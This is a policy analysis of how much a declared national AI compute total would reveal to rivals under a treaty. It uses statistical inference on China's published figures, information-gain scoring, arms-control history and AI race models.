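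The variance is the square of the standard error, so the most uncertain part receives most of the correction. Zakaria's 90 percent ranges correspond to standard errors of about 53,000 H100e for legal purchases, 350,000 for smuggling and 164,000 for domestic production. Smuggling therefore accounts for 80 percent of the combined variance.

Suppose inspectors had confirmed China's official figure of 1.61 million H100e for the end of 2025, and the figure covered exactly the machines Zakaria counted. That figure is 211,000 below his total. The analyst would reduce the smuggling estimate by 80 percent of the gap, to about 280,000, and its standard error would fall from 350,000 to 155,000. The standard error for domestic production would fall only from 164,000 to 149,000.

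This calculation is rough because Zakaria's range for smuggling is lopsided. It also wouldn't work with the figure China publishes now, which may cover different machines and could easily be off by more than the 211,000. But a treaty would require a clear definition of what the total covers and some inspection. If China made its total reliable enough to check compliance, it could also show the American government how many chips smugglers had brought in.

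Inspectors want the upper limit that worried Tenet. If a state declares 100,000 H100e and a rival has located 85,000, the rival knows there are 15,000 more to find. If it has located all 100,000, it can stop searching or start looking for chips the state did not declare. An intelligence agency would count what the rival learns as a loss, but under a treaty it is part of verification. The previous section's method of subtracting civilian use to find military chips also depends on such a limit.

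Officials often announce percentages about computing, such as growth rates, regional shares and the share of capacity they expect to go to inference, and companies may describe what share of a national or provincial network they run. China's published growth rate for September 2026, for example, lets anyone calculate the previous September's total. Officials who want to protect an amount therefore have to watch for percentages in speeches as well as in the declaration.

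### Several Chinese totals as equations

China publishes more than one compute total, and an analyst can treat each as an equation:

national total = sum of all the provinces

national total = eight national hubs + everywhere else

national total = machines connected to the national dispatch platform + machines not connected

Inner Mongolia is one of the hubs, the regions the government has chosen as centres for computing. Its reported total of 277 EFLOPS is about 280,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's count, the Horinger and VNET sites make up 73 percent of that, leaving about 76,000 H100e for the other sites.

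The dates don't match exactly, and Epoch's figures for individual sites have been badly wrong before. Even so, an analyst with the provincial total has a good idea of how much remains to be found in Inner Mongolia, perhaps one more site the size of Horinger or several smaller ones. The national total would not have helped, because it would leave well over a million H100e that could be anywhere in the country. Provincial totals are also easier to combine with satellite images, since the analyst has a smaller area to search.

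The hubs' share of the national total adds another constraint. If the eight hubs held 80 percent of the 1,590 EFLOPS that China reported for the end of 2025, they would have 1,272 EFLOPS between them, and the rest of the country would have 318. Subtracting Inner Mongolia's 277 would leave 995 for the other seven hubs. If six of those seven published their figures, anyone could calculate the last one, even if its government had withheld it.

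These subtractions work only if the totals cover the same machines on the same date. The gap of about 130 EFLOPS between the two Chinese agencies' figures for July 2026 is nearly half of Inner Mongolia's capacity. An analyst who subtracted one agency's provincial figures from the other agency's national total could infer a large hidden cluster that does not exist.

The dispatch platform's connection figure is the easiest of these to misread. The platform is meant to steer computing work to available machines. At the end of March 2026, officials reported that 1,370 of the country's 1,880 EFLOPS were connected to it, leaving 510 EFLOPS, or about 516,000 H100e, unconnected. By the end of July, the data administration's monitoring platform, which appears to be the same system, covered 1,450 of 2,450 EFLOPS. In four months, the unconnected part grew to 1,000 EFLOPS, while the connected part grew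 by only 80.

The near-doubling of unconnected capacity has much more ordinary explanations than a secret programme. New data centres may join the platform months after they open, and large internet companies that use all their own machines have little reason to open them to others. The two figures may also come from different counts. Most importantly, officials included the unconnected machines in the published national total, whereas a government hiding a data centre would more likely leave it out of both figures.

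### What a rival can get by dividing totals

An analyst can also divide one total by another to get an average. For 30 September 2009, the Pentagon declared a stockpile of 5,113 warheads, and the US Department of Energy declared an inventory of 95.4 tonnes of plutonium. That is an average of 18.7 kilograms of plutonium per warhead.

This is far too high as an estimate of the plutonium in an American warhead. The Department of Energy has declassified the statement that 4 kilograms is enough for a nuclear explosive. Much of the plutonium in the inventory was not in the stockpile. Some came from dismantled weapons, some was surplus or unsuitable for weapons, and some was in several thousand retired warheads that were awaiting dismantlement and not counted in the 5,113. A rival would need to know how much plutonium was in the 5,113 warheads alone to get a useful average, and even that average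 would hide differences between designs.

Compute and electricity would make a more revealing pair, because a treaty could easily require both for the same buildings. From the earlier figures, a megawatt runs about 480 H100e of Huawei's Ascend chips at Horinger, or up to 1,400 H100e of recent Nvidia chips. Suppose a state declared AI data centres with an average of 800 H100e per megawatt, and used only these two kinds of chip. If x is the share of power that goes to Nvidia chips:

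480 × (1 − x) + 1,400 × x = 800

This gives x = 0.35, so about a third of the power would supply roughly 61 percent of the computing. A rival would learn how heavily the state depended on foreign chips without seeing any purchase records. If the rival also knew how many of those chips had been bought legally, it could estimate how many had been smuggled.

Real fleets contain many more kinds of chip, including older Nvidia models that fall between the two ratios, so the answer would be less exact. Dividing the total by the number of chips would give the average speed per chip, which would help narrow down the mixture. The register in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lists chip types, so a rival with access to it wouldn't need these calculations. They matter for a state that plans to declare only totals and assumes this will keep the details secret.

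### Classification by compilation

American secrecy rules already cover combinations like these. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that is sensitive enough to classify and that the individual items don't reveal. Under such a rule, a government could publish its total compute but keep the matching power total secret, arguing that together they reveal its dependence on foreign chips.

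The rule is easiest to apply when officials hold all the pieces of information themselves. Mosaic arguments in court usually also involve whatever a rival may have collected elsewhere, which officials may not know or may not want to disclose. In a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article on the mosaic theory and freedom of information, the legal scholar David Pozen objected that such claims are hard to test and easy to abuse. Almost any fact might be revealing when combined with other, unknown facts, so an agency can use the theory to withhold nearly anything.

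In 1998 Tenet argued that a disclosure could do damage by making the picture more identifiable, even without completing it. No outsider could disprove this without knowing what the other pieces were. The CIA was then also withholding the intelligence budget totals for 1947 and 1948, which Aftergood considered impossible to justify after it had released those for 1997 and 1998. But Pozen's criticism does not show that mosaic claims are false. The calculations for Inner Mongolia and for chips per megawatt use ordinary published numbers, and a rival could do both in a few minutes.

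Unlike Tenet's public declarations, those calculations specify which other facts are needed and produce a result that someone can check. A state deciding whether to declare its compute could demand the same of its own security officials. It could also give one group of analysts the proposed total and everything a rival is likely to know, give a second group the same material without the total, and compare both groups' answers with the truth. Pike tried something like this with the 1997 and 1998 intelligence totals, but he had only public sources. A government could add the secrets it believes its rival has already stolen, though it would have to guess at any thefts it hasn't detected.

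## Measuring how much each kind of total would add

Security officials can usually think of some way a rival might exploit a declaration. To find out how much it would actually reveal, a government can score it in four steps:

1. State the secret as a quantity, such as the capability of the country's best model.
2. Write down the rival's prior estimate of that quantity, including its range.
3. Work out what the rival would believe after learning the declared figure.
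4. Compare the uncertainty before and after.

Statisticians use the same method to choose experiments. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace it to Lindley's 1956 proposal to pick the experiment with the largest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most. A state choosing what to declare instead wants a figure that answers the treaty's question while giving rivals the least information about its secrets.

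The score depends on which secret the government writes down. Huan and colleagues give the example of placing one sensor near a substance spreading from an unknown source. The best position for locating the source is quite different from the best position for predicting how much of the substance will later reach a given point. Similarly, an exact compute total removes all doubt about the total but may barely change a rival's estimate of the country's best model.

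The usual unit of information gain is the bit. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely. If the rival's estimate is bell-shaped, gaining one bit halves the width of its range:

information gain in bits = ½ × log₂(variance before ÷ variance after)

Halving the standard deviation divides the variance by four, and half of log₂ 4 is one.

### What an exact total adds about capability

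Suppose the secret is the effective compute of the country's best model, meaning its training compute adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it:

effective compute = national total × allocation × efficiency

Allocation here includes the leading developer's share, the share given to one run, utilisation and duration. The three terms multiply, so their errors are easiest to measure in powers of ten. For example, a standard deviation of 0.3 is a factor of about two. If the errors are independent, their variances add.

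| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation (powers of ten) | Variance (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|
| National total | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| Allocation | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| Efficiency, low case | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Efficiency, high case | 0.63 | 0.396 |

The figure for the total comes from ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. The figure for allocation is calculated by treating the earlier illustrative ranges as independent 90 percent ranges. The high case for efficiency is the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found among models from the same developer. The low case is an assumed value for a rival that knows the developer's methods unusually well.

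In the low case, the three variances add up to 0.218. Learning the exact total removes 0.017 of that, or about 8 percent, a gain of 0.06 bits. In the high case, it removes about 3 percent, a gain of 0.02 bits.

In the low case, the rival's 90 percent range for effective compute would shrink from 34-fold to 30-fold. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the range would narrow from about 16 months of progress to about 15. This applies only to a model that the rival can't test.

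### Why the largest run reveals more

A state that declared the exact training compute of its largest run would remove the uncertainty that comes from both the total and its allocation. In the low case, this would remove 59 percent of the variance, a gain of 0.6 bits, and shrink the 34-fold range to about tenfold. In the high case, it would remove 24 percent of the variance, a gain of 0.2 bits.

The difference comes from allocation, whose variance is more than six times that of the total. Outsiders can count chips from sales records, customs data and satellite images, but they have few ways to see how developers divide those chips among their projects. The size of the largest run reflects that division. Even declaring only the leading developer's share of national compute would remove about 21 percent of the variance in the low case, well over twice as much as declaring the total would.

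Once a rival knows the size of the run, learning the total adds no information about that model, as long as the errors are independent. The rival is still uncertain about how good the developer's methods are, and can't learn this from any count of chips or operations.

### When a total would reveal more

The small score for a total depends on the rival already having a good estimate. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) illustrates this with two tests for the same condition, whose expected information gain changes with how likely the condition was beforehand. ChinaTalk says it is sure of its figure only to within an order of magnitude, which is much less confidence than its range suggests. If that means a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of ten in either direction, an exact total would remove 65 percent of the variance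 in the low case and 42 percent in the high case. A country whose chips nobody has tried to count would therefore reveal far more by declaring a total than China would.

Correlated errors could also raise the score. If a rival has overlooked one enormous training site, it will underestimate both the country's total computing power and how concentrated that power is. A larger total than the rival expected would therefore also suggest that the biggest run has a larger share. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.5, an exact total removes 34 percent of the variance in the low case and 15 percent in the high case.

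If the overlooked chips are instead scattered among many small owners, the correlation is negative. At −0.5, the total removes less than 1 percent in either case. Smuggled chips in China may fit this pattern better, since many reach buyers through small dealers. But a state with a concentrated secret programme should assume a positive correlation.

An average score can also badly understate the effect of a surprising figure. Suppose inspectors confirmed that China had 10 million H100e instead of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. The rival's range for effective compute would still narrow only from 34-fold to 30-fold in the low case, but the centre of that range would rise 3.6-fold, equal to about six months of progress. Huan and colleagues also define information gain as the average difference between beliefs before and after a result. By that definition, the confirmed figure would provide about 1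 bit, more than 15 times the average.

*A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) reviews a simple case in which the usual measure goes wrong. An attacker knows that a secret code is 00, 10 or 11, and thinks there is a 7 in 8 chance that it is 00. A program's output then rules out 00, so the attacker learns that the first digit is 1. The attacker's measured uncertainty still rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, because the two remaining codes are equally likely.

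An average over all possible outputs suits someone who has to approve a system before knowing what it will produce. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) also gives measures based on the worst possible output. But a government deciding whether to declare its compute already knows the figure, so it should measure how much that particular figure would reveal.

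Soares and colleagues propose judging an attacker's success against the best available knowledge of the secret instead of the attacker's own beliefs. A government can do this easily because it knows how good its best model is. It may find that declaring its compute total would mislead a rival. For example, if a country has many chips but has done only modest training runs, declaring a large total would push the rival's estimate of the country's best model further above the truth.

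### The value of an upper limit

A verified total also rules out extreme possibilities, though this hardly affects an average. If inspectors confirmed 2.8 million H100e, a 100-day run at 35 percent utilisation could use at most about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. In the calculation above, a rival with a central estimate of 2.8 million would already put the chance of a larger run at only a few in a million. But the bell-shaped curve is least reliable at its extremes, and a defence ministry that plans for the worst case may be keeping chips in reserve in case a rival does a larger run. A firm limit could matter more to that ministry than a slightly better central estimate.

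Koopmanschap and Barten use a similar limit to estimate how much computing power anyone could be hiding. They note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, roughly the size of the largest possible hidden cluster. Declarations of ownership could lower that limit further.

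A total also limits each of its parts, and this can expose a single owner. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, explain how European statistical offices guard against this when they publish business data. Under the test they recommend, an office treats a total as unsafe to publish if:

total − largest contribution − second-largest contribution < p% of the largest contribution

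The second-largest contributor could subtract its own figure from such a total and estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p percent. The office chooses p and keeps it secret.

China's total for June 2026 passes this test easily if the contributors are data centres. After subtracting the VNET and Horinger sites, about 2 million H100e remain, 16 times the capacity of the larger site. A small country's total might fail. Suppose it declares 20,000 H100e, of which one cluster has 17,000 and another has 2,000. The remaining 1,000 is only 6 percent of the largest cluster, so the total fails if p is 10. The owner of the smaller cluster could subtract its own 2,000 and learn that the largest has at most 18,000, so declaring the national total would nearly reveal the largest cluster's size.

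### Comparing the candidate quantities

A treaty could require other figures instead of total speed or the largest run. The capability column below gives the share of variance each figure would remove in the low and high cases for efficiency.

| Quantity | Compliance question | Capability | Timing | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Are any known chips missing? | Same as total speed if listed by type, otherwise less | A jump may precede a new model by 5 to 15 months | Little, unless the list names owners |
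| Total speed | Is the country within a national cap? | 8% or 3% | Same as chips owned | Limits what the state could mobilise |
| Data-centre power | Do the declared chips fit the power supply? | 4% or 1% | May show expansion before the chips arrive | Little |
| Total training FLOP in a year | Is the country within a training budget? | 17% or 7% | Weak, unless reports are frequent | Little |
| Largest run | Did any run exceed the FLOP limit? | 59% or 24% | Strong if it includes the completion date | Little, unless it states the model's purpose |
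| Largest cluster | Does any cluster exceed the speed limit? | About 34% or 14% | Suggests how large the next run could be | Little, unless it names the user |
| Civilian–military division | Are the armed forces within their own limit? | Almost nothing | A series could date a military build-up | Reveals the size of the military stock |

A count of chips is less informative than total speed because chips differ so much in speed. By ChinaTalk's figures, a B200 is about 17 times as fast as an H20, but each counts as one chip. A count of each type would let a rival calculate the total speed and see which chips are suitable for training.

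Data-centre power is a rough substitute for speed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) warns that energy measurements may reveal only large violations because energy use gives only a coarse estimate of FLOP. If the earlier ratios of 480 to 1,400 H100e per megawatt are a 90 percent range, an estimate based on power is about as uncertain as ChinaTalk's. Combining the two would then remove a little under half as much variance as an exact total would. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for computation because electricity has many other uses.

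In the entry for total training FLOP, we assume that the rival no longer has to estimate utilisation or duration, but still has to guess the leading developer's share and the share that went to one run. This total is more revealing than total speed because it excludes the computation used to serve customers.

The calculation for the largest cluster assumes a 90 percent chance that the largest run used between a quarter and all of that cluster. It probably overstates the gain for a well-known site, since rivals already have an estimate from satellite images. It could understate the gain for a site like Alibaba's at Zhangbei, where Epoch AI's estimate fell by three-quarters within weeks. A cluster's size is also less informative about a run that uses several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a developer evading a ban might spread a run across many groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

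The largest run also reveals the most about timing. A rival that sees a jump in the national total can place the next model's release only within a ten-month window. If it instead learns when a large run finished, it can expect a release one to six months later, allowing for post-training and testing. That five-month window is half as long, a gain of about one bit.

### What treaties would need to know

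Wasil and colleagues focus on two possible violations, training runs above a FLOP limit and data centres above a capacity limit. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set similar thresholds. Two cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second (roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100e). None of the thresholds applies to a whole country's computing power.

These proposals therefore need information about the largest runs and clusters, which are the figures in the table that reveal the most about capability. A national total is much safer to disclose, but the proposed limits don't apply to it. It can still help inspectors check that the declared runs and clusters account for all the country's chips.

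The civilian–military division would show how many chips the armed forces own, but not whether they had complied with a rule based on training data. Baker and colleagues consider a rule restricting frontier models specialised for military purposes, and suggest that negotiators might define it by the training data, such as data about weapons.

It would, however, reveal the size of the military's stock precisely. If a rival thinks that a country's armed forces have between 10,000 and 300,000 H100e, and the country declares a figure that is accurate to within 10 percent, the rival gains about four bits of information about that stock.

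If a state withheld only the military figure, anyone could calculate it by subtracting the civilian figure from the total. Hundepool and colleagues describe how statistical offices prevent this by also hiding a second category. A state with only two categories would have to hide both and publish only the combined total.

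## When knowledge of a rival's compute calms or inflames competition

A score in bits measures how much a declaration narrows a rival's estimate, but not whether the rival will act differently. Suppose the American government would tighten its chip controls only if it thought China had more than 3 million H100e. Verified totals of 2.6 million and 3.4 million both fall well within ChinaTalk's range, but only the higher one would lead to tighter controls. If the government meant to tighten the controls at any plausible figure, even an exact total would not change its decision.

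Most research on how states use such knowledge concerns weapons, so applying it to compute takes some guesswork.

### Enough to assure, enough to exploit

Two states in an arms race could usually save money by agreeing in advance on the outcome the race would produce. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse the inspections that would verify such a deal because inspectors would also learn things that could help the other side in a later arms race or war. They consider the common explanation for the lack of deals, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because inspections can prove compliance.

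In their mathematical model, one state might arm, and the other might respond with sanctions, air strikes or more weapons of its own. Under a deal, the first state doesn't arm and the second offers it better terms, which it withdraws if it catches the first one cheating. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state will not arm secretly if:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

In each period, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two states together, G is what successful arming would gain, and k is what an attempt costs. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, the monitoring state needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If G is 80, it needs at least a 67 percent chance, so monitoring has to be closer when a weapon would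 shift the balance of power more.

This sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and exploit its knowledge. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal can last.

Iraq's weapons inspections in the 1990s failed for this reason, according to Coe and Vaynman. To be sure that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these places even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it feared the visits would help the United States overthrow the regime.

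Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they would have exposed its weakness. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers also worried that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

A national compute total doesn't reveal where computing facilities are, so it wouldn't help a saboteur the way a tour of Saddam's palaces would have. But it could expose weakness, as Britain feared. If the total were lower than rivals had assumed, they and the state's allies would learn that the state has less computing power for training models, serving users or mobilising in a crisis.

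The total also provides little assurance. A training run just above a strict treaty's limit would be too small to detect in the total, so the total could not provide the minimum assurance such a treaty needs. Inspections of data centres might provide it, but they would expose much more information.

The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s without inspections, because spies could easily count ships that took years to build. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. A large AI data centre is about as easy to spot as a battleship under construction, but its work is as hard to classify as an aircraft factory's. States may therefore find it easier to agree on the size of the largest sites than on what happens inside them.

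### What states choose to reveal

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state would already have published any information that helped it, so monitoring can only reveal what hurts it. This assumption seems too strong for compute, because outsiders have good reason to doubt a figure that a government publishes without inspection. A strong state might therefore welcome inspectors who could confirm its figure.

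A state may also hide a strength because revealing it would let rivals counter it, even though a strength that rivals don't know about can't deter them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of the US Navy's success in tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. American leaders kept it secret for fear of countermeasures, such as quieter submarines. A spy ring then told the Soviets about the tracking, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

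Green and Long recommend asking how hard the capability would be to replace and how easily the rival could counter it. In 1983, for example, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2019), a later article on Cold War submarine hunting, found that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival can respond effectively.

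Disclosing a compute total does much less damage to a country's capability than disclosing a submarine-tracking method, because chips keep working after a rival has counted them. But the risk still depends on how the rival can respond. China can do little to reduce the American stock of chips, whereas the United States can restrict China's supply. This suggests that Washington should be more willing than Beijing to publish a total, but in practice Beijing is the one that does.

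One explanation is that China's figure leaves out the most sensitive details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a state can advertise what its forces can do while hiding the technical data. China's total shows the scale of its computing but not how many of the chips are foreign, smuggled or idle. A treaty register that listed chip types would reveal much of this information.

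### Models of a technology race

Even if a declaration exposes no weakness, it could change how carefully a rival develops AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

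Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, the safety levels are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, both choose s = μ ÷ 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = own capability ÷ (1 + e).
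- If everyone knows both capabilities, the leader chooses s = its lead ÷ e.

Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the outcome is always safest when developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. That is no longer realistic, because developers test their AI systems and have a fair idea of how good they are. A treaty can only affect how much they know about each other.

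When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. If skill matters a lot, the teams are more likely to be strong and close together than to both be weak, so making capabilities public is more dangerous.

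The result reverses when enmity and the importance of skill are both low. In the last row of the table, a leader with a lead of 0.25 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if capabilities are public. If they are private, a team would need a capability of 0.75 to be that careful, and no team has more than 0.5.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states:

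chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the states' scores, and m is the race's "decisiveness", or how reliably a small lead brings victory. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20.

In the example they plot, with e at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. As m falls, luck plays a larger part and cutting corners gains a state less. Two states that know they are close therefore quickly become more careful, while states that don't know each other's capabilities adjust more slowly. But in a perfectly decisive race with the same settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk at about 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public.

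It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with the late stages of a project, when researchers know what will work. The 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same developer suggests that luck and method still matter a great deal, which favours openness. But a government may expect a small lead to become permanent once AI systems do most AI research. Daley thinks a leader that expects this has no incentive to accept monitoring.

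The models also exaggerate how much a compute total can calm or inflame competition. They compare complete ignorance of a rival's capability with exact knowledge of it, whereas by the earlier calculation a total would remove only 3 to 8 percent of the variance in a rival's estimate. And in these models a state can respond only by changing its own safety level, not by imposing export controls, sabotaging a data centre or negotiating.

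### The missile gap

The best-known case of an arms build-up fed by poor information began in 1957, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviets hoped that the United States would give up the race if it believed it was far behind. Instead, the United States rapidly expanded its missile force. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* recounts how John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap a theme of his presidential campaign.

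American estimates of Soviet missile strength varied widely. In 1960 the CIA projected that the Soviet Union would have 150 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Army and Navy expected 50 and the Air Force 200. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

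Credible disclosure might have prevented some of the build-up, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think it could have prevented a dangerous race. But it would also have shown the United States how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Soviet leaders had the same reason for secrecy as the British Admiralty in the 1930s, and their bluff hid the shortage for about four years.

Better information didn't stop the build-up either. Roswell Gilpatric, who was deputy secretary of defense in 1961, told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that officials had concluded by February or March of that year that the missile gap was in America's favour. Emery-Xu and colleagues count about 40 American missiles in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the growth came after officials had reached that conclusion. General Thomas Power, who led the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, wanted 10,000 missiles. Domestic politics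 and the military's own ambitions must explain part of the growth.

A speech by Gilpatric in October 1961 helped make American superiority public. The Soviets did not simply accept it. In March 1963 American intelligence analysts saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match the number of American missiles, but expected it to offset them "by other means", according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). They thought it might combine missile defences with a smaller but effective strike force.

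Estimates of China's compute are probably off by much less than the CIA's projection of 150 missiles. That projection was 6 to 15 times the later estimate, whereas the high end of ChinaTalk's range is only 2.7 times the low end. A verified total would therefore correct less exaggeration. Fears about unreleased models and secret projects are a closer parallel to the missile projection because they could be badly wrong, but a compute total would do little to correct them.

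### Four surprises and how a rival might respond

A declared total could show that a state is further ahead than its rival thought, further behind, about level, or growing faster. Nobody has yet seen how governments respond to a verified compute total, so what follows is inference from the weapons cases and race models.

If the declarer is further ahead, the rival may stop trying to match it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that countries such as Argentina and Brazil technically could build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to race against powers far ahead of them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivalry is only moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state will not use a risky technology until it catches up. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when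 enmity is high.

A rival that can't match the declarer's chips could look for cheaper ways to compete, such as distilling the declarer's models or stealing them. It might propose a cap on compute, though the declarer would have the most to lose by accepting. Export controls would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. Sabotage would become more tempting if the rival thought the lead might become permanent. The declared total would strengthen the rival's motive, but the rival would still have to find the data centres by other means.

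If the declarer is further behind, its rival has less reason to race and can be more careful. Albert Einstein later said that he would not have supported the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But knowing that a rival is weak doesn't guarantee restraint. According to an account that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war.

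The rival might also exploit the weakness. An American government that saw a low Chinese total could conclude that its export controls were working and tighten them further, hoping to extend its lead. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double that lead in 2027. Washington might also offer China less in negotiations. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Meirowitz and Sartori, who argue that states hide their capabilities to get better terms, even when this makes war more likely. Sabotage would be less urgent against a state that was already behind, but it could help keep that state behind.

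A weak state therefore has good reason to keep its total secret, unless its rival already overestimates it. Secrecy may then win the weak state some respect for a while, as it did for the Soviet Union, but the rival may build up its own forces in response.

The race could be most dangerous when rivals' compute totals are about equal. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information and maximum enmity, a leader with a lead of only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1. Sabotage would also be more useful in a close race, because even a short delay could change who leads. President Eisenhower gave little priority to launching an American satellite quickly until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then made speed a priority and launched its own satellite four months later.

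Equality could also make a treaty easier to negotiate, because the same cap would constrain both states about equally. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable, so this advantage might not be enough if both governments consider AI decisive. Equal totals would also reopen arguments over export controls, since some American officials would want to tighten controls that had failed to preserve a lead and others would want to abandon them. Equal totals don't mean equally capable models, and a government that assumed they did might rush to beat a competitor that was well behind.

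If the declarer is growing faster than expected, the rival may feel it has to act soon. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Bas and Coe, who found that preventive war depends more on how soon a state is expected to finish arming than on whether it is arming at all. A rival that expects to lose its lead has a similar reason to race, impose export controls or attempt sabotage while these could still make a difference. It also has a reason to seek a treaty quickly, but the declarer may prefer to wait until its negotiating position is stronger. The rival is unlikely to relax unless it has an innocent explanation for the growth.

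A country's published compute total often rises for reasons other than real growth, and a rival may not learn of them in time. A new number format, or a switch from chips rented abroad to chips at home, could raise China's published total without giving its developers any more compute. If a rival mistook either change for real growth, it could start a build-up that would be hard to stop. A state can reduce this danger by recalculating its earlier totals whenever it changes what it counts.

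## Whether a useful total can be made strategically uninformative

A state could avoid most of these reactions if it could prove its compliance with a figure that revealed nothing else useful to a rival. Such a figure would be strategically uninformative, in that a treaty partner could use it to check whether the state had kept to a limit, but it would change none of the partner's other decisions about its own forces, programmes or policy.

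A figure can meet this standard even if it contains some information, as long as it contains too little to matter. Suppose a rival would start a crash programme if it thought another country's best secret model probably exceeded some threshold of effective compute. If the rival's central estimate is half the threshold, learning the exact national total would change its decision only if the total were more than twice as large as expected. On ChinaTalk's range for China, the chance of that is about 1 percent. If the central estimate is only 20 percent below the threshold, the total would need to be only 25 percent larger than expected, and the chance of that is about 23 percent.

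By the earlier calculation, the rival learns at most 0.06 bits about the model from the total, on average, in both cases. So the state also has to judge how close its rivals are to a decision, which they are unlikely to reveal.

### How outside knowledge can unlock a secret

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful database can meet this standard in general. In its example, a woman's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who hears that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little from that alone, but can calculate her height after looking up the average.

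A declared compute total could expose a secret when combined with other information. If a rival learned from a memo that a secret cluster had a twentieth of the country's compute, a declared total of 2 million H100e would let it calculate that the cluster had 100,000 H100e.

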